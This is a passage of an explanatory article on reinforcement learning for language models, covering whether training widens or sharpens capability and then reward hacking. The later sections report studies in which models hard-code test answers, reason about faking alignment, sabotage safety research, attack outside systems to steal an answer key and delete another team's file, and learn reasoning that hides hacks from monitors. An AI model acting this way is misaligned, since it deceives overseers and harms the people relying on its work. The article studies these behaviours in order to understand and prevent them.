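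The difference between GRPO and imitation is clearer. On two-step questions, the GRPO model solved nine problems that the imitation model didn't, while the imitation model solved one that the GRPO model didn't. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the imitation model did worse than the starting model, so much of the gap may exist because imitation harmed the model. Its attempts also became much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it used an average of 15 different sequences of search queries, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the GRPO model. In Wu and colleagues' maths experiment, by contrast, supervised training on written solutions widened the range of problems solved. The quality and variety of the examples probably matter more than imitation itself.

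Sixty-four failures don't show that a problem was out of reach either, since they only rule out a success rate above about 4.6%.

On two-step questions with a single attempt, the starting model was right 36.3% of the time and the GRPO model only 33.5%, even though GRPO had trained the model to be right more often. The GRPO model overtook the starting model at about four attempts, and its lead then grew. Zhai and colleagues describe this as trading a little reliability for a wider range, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found in maths.

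A simpler possible explanation is the slightly greater variety of the trained model's searches, which could lower pass@1 and raise pass@k at large k, as a higher sampling temperature can. All the models here sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Running the starting model at a slightly higher temperature would show whether training achieved anything that a change of settings couldn't. Zhai and colleagues list such tests among the most urgent next steps.

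Their explanation of what training does is also closer to sharpening than their headline claim suggests. They conclude that training makes the model favor those of its existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer, without adding many new ones. Both models gained little from being allowed more than two searches, so training didn't teach the agent to build longer chains of searches.

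They also suggest that training mostly changes how the agent reasons about search results, not what it searches for, but the evidence is thin. The trained model's reasoning was harder to predict using the starting model than its search queries were. However, queries often repeat names from the question or an earlier result, which would make them easier to predict in any model's attempts. When the researchers combined one model's searches with the other's reasoning, accuracy changed by less than two points, within a margin of error of about four.

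### More reliable office work

Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a larger test, with a different result. The agent handles support requests for five fictional organisations, including a shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. It can look up and change records, and question a simulated customer or employee. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, so a missing refund or a duplicate ticket counts as a failure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that 477 of the 507 test tasks are graded on the database alone, so an agent that makes the right changes in those tasks but describes them wrongly still passes.

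The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B for 50 steps of GRPO with this pass/fail reward. The model then attempted each test task 20 times. It had not trained on any of these tasks. The table gives the results as reported in PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's announcement.

| Result over 20 attempts per task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
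| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

After training, the number of tasks the agent always solved nearly tripled, while the number it could solve at all fell by seven. Microsoft's researchers interpret this as sharpening, citing Yue and colleagues. They suggest that training concentrated the model on approaches that work repeatedly, and that some rarer approaches may have disappeared.

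The net fall of seven tasks could be due to chance, depending on how many tasks the model gained and lost. If it gained 15 and lost 22, for example, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The safer conclusion is that this training did not noticeably widen the range of tasks the agent could solve.

Counting only tasks solved in all 20 attempts also makes a gain in reliability look larger. An agent that solves a task 95% of the time has a 36% chance of solving it in all 20 attempts. At 99%, the chance is 82%.

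In one test task from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks the agent to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The starting model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, the model left the booking unchanged every time, and 19 attempts ended with every record correct. The starting model already got this right in a quarter of its attempts, so training made an existing behaviour consistent.

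The choice of training tasks made this kind of result likely. The researchers first ran the starting model on a larger pool of tasks and estimated its success rate $\rho$ on each one. For $k$ successes in $n$ attempts, they used the distribution

$$\rho\mid k,n\sim\text{Beta}\big(k+\tfrac12,\ n-k+\tfrac12\big)$$

and sorted each task into the band of success rates that held most of the probability. They discarded tasks in the band below 8% as too hard and tasks at 90% or above as too easy, which left 187. A task with no success in eight attempts, for example, would count as too hard.

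Training on half-solved tasks avoids using compute on groups with no success, but it excludes the tasks on which a model could learn to do something it almost never does. The run was also small, at about 7,200 attempts before counting replacements for tied groups. So ThinkingBox shows what a short run on half-solved tasks does to an agent, but gives little evidence about longer training on harder ones.

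It is also unclear how far the gain carries over to other kinds of work. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's post describes the test as outside the training distribution, but the documentation for Microsoft's code does not, and says the test tasks come from the same workflow domains.

### Software agents and near-misses

Most tests of software agents report only how often one attempt succeeds. Golubev and colleagues, for example, compare their agent with several others by success rate before and after training. SWE-agent-LM-32B rose from 14.3% to 40.2% and R2EGym-Agent-32B from 7.0% to 34.4%, but these gains could come from new solutions or from greater reliability. Zhai and colleagues criticize agent benchmarks in general, including those for web tasks, for the same reason.

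Golubev and colleagues also gave their own agent ten attempts per bug. That is too few to settle the question, because in Yue and colleagues' maths tests the starting models caught up with the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

Failed attempts can also help show how far a starting model was from success. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) looked at 83 failed attempts by a starting model on DeepSWE, a software benchmark. In 84% of them, the model broke none of the tests that had passed before it began. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests that the task required it to fix. On such tasks, a model needs only to stop making one or two remaining mistakes to succeed.

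The trained model also took fewer steps per attempt, with the median falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, which consists of command-line tasks. Shorter attempts leave fewer chances for mistakes, so training can also raise success rates this way, without teaching the model a new method.

The same paper examines tasks that the trained model "newly solves", meaning that the starting model failed an attempt and the trained model passed one. This is a weak test of novelty, because a task that both models pass half the time would count as newly solved in a quarter of such comparisons.

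A higher pass@k curve can also come from extra help during training. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) let a 72-billion-parameter agent retry its training tasks with guidance on how to solve them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 9.4% to 22.4%. The guided agent beat one trained without guidance, by a margin that grew with the number of attempts. This fits the maths experiments in which a few worked solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve. But both agents were trained, so comparing them doesn't show whether the unguided one could solve more than the starting model.

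With one attempt, a version trained to imitate successful attempts scored 20.8%, achieving 88% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

### Training on the problem itself

In the experiments described so far, researchers train a model on many tasks and then test it on others. Some systems instead keep training while they try to solve one hard problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. During the contest, it generated variations of each problem and trained on the ones it managed to prove, working toward a proof of the original. The variations served as an automatic curriculum because the model could learn from proving them before it could prove the original. It solved three of the six problems.

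In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to open problems in mathematics and to engineering contests. Their method, TTT-Discover, starts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It makes 50 updates with 512 attempts each, all on the same problem, and costs about $500.

TTT-Discover's reward is a continuous score instead of pass or fail. For example, a faster program scores higher than a slower one. The method also stores earlier solutions and has the model improve on one of them. It gives priority to solutions that have led to good results, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

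Only the single best solution matters here, so the method doesn't maximise the average reward. It maximises

$$J_\beta=\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

and gives each attempt the advantage $e^{\beta R}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]-1$, before a KL penalty. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the best attempts dominate. Suppose one of four attempts fails, two match the current record with a reward of 1, and one beats it slightly with 1.05:

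| Reward | GRPO's advantage | TTT-Discover's advantage, β = 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| 1.00 (two attempts) | +0.54 each | −0.54 each |
| 1.05 | +0.65 | +2.08 |

GRPO rewards all three working solutions almost equally, while TTT-Discover reinforces only the one that beats the record and makes the other two less likely.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also gave the untrained gpt-oss-120b the same total of 25,600 attempts at each problem and kept its best result. Most reports of new discoveries lack this comparison.

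| Problem | Best human result | Untrained model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, in microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |

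Erdős' problem asks how to split the numbers from 1 to $2n$ into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. Before this work, the best known bound was 0.380924, from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The untrained model also beat that bound, producing a result new to mathematics without any reinforcement learning on the problem. Training led to a better bound, improving on AlphaEvolve's by nearly three times as much as the untrained model did.

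TriMul is a contest to speed up a calculation used in protein-structure prediction. The untrained model's best program took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's and was far slower than the best human entry. One would expect such a result if training reached solutions that the starting model practically never produces.

However, the untrained model started from scratch every time, while TTT-Discover could build on its earlier solutions. A program called OpenEvolve also builds on earlier solutions, but keeps the model's parameters fixed. With the same model and number of attempts, it closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and TTT-Discover on both autocorrelation inequalities. On Erdős' problem, it did worse than independent attempts. Its prompts also grew so long that many responses ran out of space, so its results probably understate what search without training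 can do.

The contest's organisers reviewed the TriMul program and wrote that it used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better, mostly by merging more operations to reduce memory traffic. A large gain in practical reach therefore didn't require an unfamiliar method.

Training on a single problem can also make the search too narrow. An approach that scores badly now may lead to a better solution later, but the model will rarely return to it once training has made it unlikely. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity reward to TTT-Discover. A second network predicts how the model's internal state will change after each token. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, CURIO adjusts the reward according to how wrong the prediction was, so more surprising choices get a higher reward.

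With Qwen3 models of 8 to 235 billion parameters, CURIO beat training on the task reward alone on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. Its programs were also more varied. Without the curiosity reward, however, the diversity score on Erdős' problem fell from 290 early in training to 206 later, then rose to 331 at the end. Preventing a loss of variety may therefore be only part of why curiosity helped.

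The experiment used a model with 235 billion parameters, well above the usual size for this research, but compared only two trained versions. Feng and colleagues tested searches with an untrained model only at smaller sizes.

### New proofs without a control run

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had published proofs of these results, so the models could not have copied them from their pretraining data.

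A proof that is new to mathematics can still be within the starting model's reach, as the untrained model's result on Erdős' problem shows. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to run the model from before that training with the same tools, search procedure and number of attempts. Without such a run, the success could be due to pretraining on more mathematics, the reinforcement learning, the search procedure or just the number of attempts.

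A starting model might fail the control run even if it can produce the central idea, because it handles the tools badly or stops too early. Researchers could give it the first part of the finished proof and see whether it can continue, as Chen Yang did with solutions to competition problems. By varying how much of the proof they provide, they could find the steps that the starting model can't supply.

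### How much reinforcement learning do the largest models get?

Developers have published more about how much reinforcement learning they use than about how it changes which problems a model can solve. The table below compares the chip time used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning in three large models. It comes from a 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, by Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*.

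| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Lambert had to estimate the pretraining figure for Inkling 2 Small because its developer, Thinking Machines, gave the duration but not the number of chips. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the computation, because it spends much of its time generating attempts and uses the chips less fully. Even so, that share has clearly grown a great deal since DeepSeek-R1.

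The largest companies seem to have moved the same way. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections.

Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has the best-documented recent reinforcement learning run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion for each token. The run used 10,500 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts, about 19 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Scores kept improving as training increased, "with no sign of a plateau".

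Steady improvement could come from training that teaches the model new solutions, or from sharpening alone. If a starting model solves 30% of a benchmark's problems in one attempt and 85% within a thousand attempts, sharpening alone could raise its single-attempt score by up to 55 points. Telling the two apart would require pass@k curves for Beam before and after reinforcement learning.

A hundred million attempts may also leave relatively few for each task. Lambert estimates that current training for agents uses about a million environments. If Beam's attempts were spread evenly over that many, each environment would get about 100, whereas TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem. To find a very rare solution in so few attempts, the model would have to learn something from other tasks that makes that solution more likely, as happened when training on short chains of functions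 helped with longer ones.

The starting model is also becoming harder to define. Lambert doubts that any model still starts reinforcement learning with minimal reasoning ability, because developers now include worked reasoning in earlier training. Some of that reasoning comes from models already trained with reinforcement learning. For example, DeepSeek-AI used DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output to help prepare the starting model for DeepSeek-R1, then alternated between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

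Each round therefore starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. If every round raised the success rate on a hard problem fivefold, five rounds would take it from 0.01% to 31%. Comparing the model before and after any one round would show only a modest gain on a problem it could already solve occasionally, even though the original model would have needed thousands of attempts to solve it.

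## What unwanted behaviour does a trajectory-level reward reinforce?

An outcome reward makes everything in a passing attempt more likely, including unwanted behaviour. One example is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. If an attempt passes by exploiting a flaw in the check, training reinforces it like any other success.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives an example from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The task is to count the ways to colour a grid with three colours so that neighbouring cells never match. The researchers deliberately left a loophole in the training by giving the full reward to any program that passed either the example tests shown in the prompt or the full hidden test suite. One attempt returned correct answers for three particular grids and zero for every other grid.

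If this attempt is the only one of eight that passes, GRPO gives every token in it an advantage of +2.65. Every token in the seven honest failures gets −0.38, even if one of them contains the right algorithm with a single indexing mistake. If the passing attempt read the instructions twice and included a comment describing the program as a general solution, those tokens also get +2.65.

Over many groups, only some of these behaviours keep becoming more likely. The average update to a token depends on how much that token changes the chance of passing. Reading the instructions twice doesn't change it, so the updates cancel out, as they do at any routine turn. Hard-coding the answers makes a pass nearly certain, so it becomes more likely. If the false comment comes after the hard-coded answers, the result is already settled and the comment's updates cancel out, but if it comes first and usually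 leads to hard-coding, it becomes more likely too.

Better credit assignment doesn't remove the problem. If hard-coding the answers raised the model's chance of passing from 5% to nearly 100%, a perfect critic would assign that step a credit of about +0.95. Training would then reinforce the hack with less noise. Preventing this requires a better check, or step scores that don't derive from the same check.

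### How does a rare hack take over?

In one coding setup, the model could pass by writing its own evaluation function. *Steering RL training* reports that before training, Qwen3-4B hacked this setup, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts, or about one in 1,100. Deng and colleagues' runs used around 256 attempts per update, so a hack that rare would turn up about once every four or five updates.

A hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, so training strengthens the more common one faster. If a model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, the honest solution's softmax score rises 20 times as fast as the hack's on average. If the model solves it honestly only 0.1% of the time, the hack's score rises ten times as fast as the honest solution's.

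Deng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They ran GRPO 325 times on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and labelled each of over 19 million attempts as correct, hacking or other. They define the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Onset came earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems then come together late in training, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. Sampling more attempts per problem could also make onset earlier, because a rare hack is then more likely to appear.

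Hacks learned on one task can carry over to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment with a loophole and then tested them on HumanEval. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 4% to 41% after supervised training and RLVR. Qwen3-8B's rose from 3% after the supervised stage to 17% after RLVR. The paper says RL "actively triggered" hacking in Qwen3-8B, but a behaviour with a 3% rate already appears in 22% of groups of eight attempts, so reinforcement of existing hacks could explain the increase.

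*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on multi-step tasks with tools and built-in shortcuts, such as inferring an answer from nearby metadata. DeepSeek-V3 took such shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both come from the same pretrained model, but V3 also had other training afterwards, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

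### Does hacking spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model began to misbehave in unrelated tests as it learned to hack its coding tasks. They had told the model about several hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were open to those hacks. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. When given code for safety research to work on, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

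The reward alone didn't determine this. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but most of the spread disappeared.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used DAPO on programming-contest problems with three loopholes, and ran the same training with the loopholes closed as a control. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most settings. When the models' knowledge of the hacks came only from training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo 3 models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

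The spread to other misbehaviour was much less consistent than the hacking itself. The two Olmo models that had learned from documents misbehaved in 6% to 13% of cases on average, and most of the increase came from a single test, "Frame Colleague", where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. The 32-billion-parameter model clearly misbehaved more than its control, but the evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model was weaker because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour. For two of the four models, the documents raised the misbehaviour score before reinforcement learning began, so they may account for part of the effect in this setup.

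The spread doesn't require reinforcement learning either. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* used supervised training on examples of hacking, after filtering out harmful advice. The resulting model tried to cheat in 94% of chess games, and GPT-4.1 models trained this way misbehaved in other ways too. This suggests that learning to cheat can cause the spread, whether the model learns it from examples or from an outcome reward with a loophole.

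In Anthropic's larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key, sometimes after describing the target as real. The checkpoint from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

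The model's misbehaviour remained aimed at scoring well. In tests without a clear grader, the model appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage, whereas the 2025 study did find sabotage. They present the model as a plausible example of what training might produce without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking, so its behaviour is not an estimate of how released models behave.

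### How often do released models cheat?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. The lowest cheating rate is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The highest is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

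Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The rates for individual models are very uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table.

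The tracker doesn't isolate the cause of that gap, because the models differ in size, pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety training, and Gray Swan has no version of each model from before its reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, warns against inferring even a general effect of model size from such comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic appear to use much of their compute on reinforcement learning, yet their models took the seven lowest places in the ranking, which is evidence that more reinforcement learning doesn't always mean more cheating.

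### Why does a reward on the output change the reasoning?

A reasoning model writes its reasoning $z$ first and then its output $y$. Suppose a designer adds a penalty for something in the output, and the program that applies the penalty never reads the reasoning. With uniform credit, the update is still

$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Big[(A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{pen}})\big(\nabla\log\pi(z)+\nabla\log\pi(y\mid z)\big)\Big]$$

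where $A_{\text{task}}$ is the advantage from the task reward and $A_{\text{pen}}$ is the penalty minus its average. The penalty multiplies the reasoning term as well as the output term.

For example, suppose a final program with hard-coded answers gets a penalty of 1. In half of the attempts, the reasoning includes an open plan to hard-code, and 90% of those programs do so. In the other half, the reasoning doesn't mention hard-coding, and 30% of the programs do it anyway. The average penalty is 0.6, so the penalty gives reasoning with an open plan an average advantage of −0.3 and reasoning that doesn't mention hard-coding an average advantage of +0.3.

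Suppose training on the reasoning then cuts open planning from 50% to 10% of attempts, and the other rates stay the same. Hard-coding falls from 60% to 36%, which is what the designer wanted. But the share of hard-coded programs whose reasoning mentions the plan also falls, from 75% to 25%. The reasoning is now a worse guide to what the model does, although nobody penalised the reasoning directly.

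Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalties on the output can have this effect, and identified two mechanisms. In the first, which the example illustrates, training reinforces reasoning that tends to come before acceptable outputs along with the outputs themselves. The second is generalisation. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid something in its output may also start to avoid it in its reasoning.

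They proposed a fix for each. The first applies the penalty only to the output tokens:

$$\mathbb E\Big[A_{\text{task}}\nabla\log\pi(z)+(A_{\text{task}}-A_{\text{pen}})\nabla\log\pi(y\mid z)\Big]$$

The second fix uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so habits learned in one don't carry over to the other through shared parameters. In experiments, the fixes gave a better combination of informative reasoning and task performance than ordinary training.

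The first fix no longer follows the true gradient of the penalised reward, because it does nothing to discourage reasoning that leads to bad outputs. In the example, training would have to lower the 90% and 30% rates through the output tokens alone. Neither fix helps if the task reward is wrong. When a hack passes the tests, $A_{\text{task}}$ is positive and reinforces the reasoning that came before the hack.

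A model's reasoning can also fail to match its output even when the output isn't penalised. Golechha and colleagues saw their models work on an honest solution in the reasoning and then submit a hack. In a comparison on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, this happened more often with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.02$ than with none. A possible reason is that the KL penalty applies to every change in token probabilities, and a hack requires changes only in the final program. The model would then incur a smaller penalty by earning the reward without changing its reasoning.

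Training can also remove reasoning altogether. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a model at first gave its answer before its reasoning, and after GRPO training it gave only a guess. Reasoning that comes after an answer can't make it more accurate, so an outcome reward gives no incentive to keep it. The author then used example prompts to make the model reason before answering.

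### Can sampling the starting model predict what training will reinforce?

If training only reweighted the starting model's outputs, one could sample that model many times, keep the attempts that pass, and read them to see which behaviours will grow. The ideal optimum with a KL penalty keeps the proportions among passing outputs, so the forecast would even include numbers. For a hack with a starting rate of 0.09%, they would be:

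| Honest solutions before training | Hacks before training | Hacks as a share of passing attempts after ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.09% | 8% |
| 0.001% | 0.09% | 99% |

On this forecast, hacks take over only on problems the model can almost never solve without hacking. In real training, they can take over on more problems than this, because a hack the model learns on one problem can spread to others.

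Deng and colleagues cite evidence that how often a model uses a hack before training helps predict when the hack takes over. The evidence comes from Prime Intellect, an AI company, which planted an arbitrary hack by rewarding responses that contained a word such as "silver", and varied the conditions. In Deng and colleagues' own runs, however, hacking could take much longer to take over in a model that hacked more before training. The timing also varied widely for the same starting model when the learning rate, problem order or number of attempts changed.

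The most common fault before training may not be the one that training makes more common. Among programs that passed only the example tests, Deng and colleagues found that ordinary wrong implementations were fairly common and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate. This may be because hard-coding passes the examples nearly every time, while a careless implementation passes only occasionally, so hard-coding has a higher average advantage. Predicting which fault will grow therefore requires each behaviour's pass rate as well as its frequency.

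SimHack, their forecasting program, goes further by simulating the training. For every problem, it tracks the probabilities $S_t$ of a correct attempt, a hack and anything else. After each simulated batch $B_t$, it updates them roughly as

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including those that spread from other problems. The researchers fitted both to ten real runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and then predicted the onset for eight training setups with the 4-billion-parameter model.

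The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median of five real runs from five other runs of the same setup gave an error of 23.5%, which shows how much the onset varies by chance. SimHack also helped choose four problem orders for which the real onset came 96.6% later on average than for four standard orders.

This is good evidence that one can forecast when a known hack will take over, but much weaker evidence that one can forecast which hacks will appear. SimHack needs earlier training runs in the same environment, a label for the hack and a detector that recognises it. If a behaviour never appears in the initial samples, the program assigns it a small positive probability because it has no measurement to use.

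EleutherAI, a research organisation, tried to estimate the probability of exploits too rare to sample directly. It used *importance sampling*, which draws attempts from a different distribution $q$, where the exploit is common, and weights each one by how likely the model $p$ is to write it:

$$P(\text{exploit})=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ is an exploit}]\right]$$

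Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. This can happen when $q$ rarely produces the versions of the exploit that the model would write. But the trend in the estimates perfectly separated the exploit types that later emerged from those that did not. EleutherAI cautions that the setting may not be realistic and that the method still needs testing in actual reinforcement learning runs.

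Results from one environment may not carry over to another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and found that reinforcement learning produced less hacking in Qwen3 models than the researchers had expected. By contrast, Deng and colleagues' Qwen3 models often came to hack in most of their attempts. EleutherAI's supervised experiments suggested that GPT-OSS models generalise hacking more readily, but in Golechha and colleagues' experiment these were the models that failed to learn it from documents.

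Chance also limits any forecast of which behaviour training will reinforce. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, training runs started from the same policy, which had no preference between the two best actions, but ended with very different mixtures of them. Later learning moved towards whichever action the early samples had favoured. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the variation.

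Testing the starting model can miss rare hacks that later appear in training, because training can involve far more attempts. Finding a hack with a rate of 0.09% at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,300 attempts. A test of that size would miss a hack with a rate of one in 20,000 about 85% of the time. Deng and colleagues' runs averaged 59,000 attempts, so an average run would be expected to produce that hack about three times even if its probability never rose. Beam's run included over 100 million attempts, so it could be expected to produce even a hack with a rate of one in 100 million. Ruling out a hack that rare beforehand, with the same confidence, would take about 300 million attempts by the starting model, more than the training run used.

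Hacks with several steps are even harder to find in advance. If an exploit needs five unusual actions and the starting model takes each one 1% of the time, the whole sequence occurs once in ten billion attempts. If training on other tasks raises each action to 30%, the exploit appears about once in 400 attempts, and sampling from later checkpoints could then catch it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, also look for warning signs during training by measuring whether a model has learned to predict what the check will accept. They report that this measure forecasts hacking while the visible rate is still low.

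Sampling on the training tasks can also miss behaviour that appears only in other settings. Qi and colleagues knew in advance that their 80 environments were hackable, and sampling might well have shown which hacks would become more common. But the attacks on outside infrastructure appeared in different tests, and the starting checkpoint had never made one.
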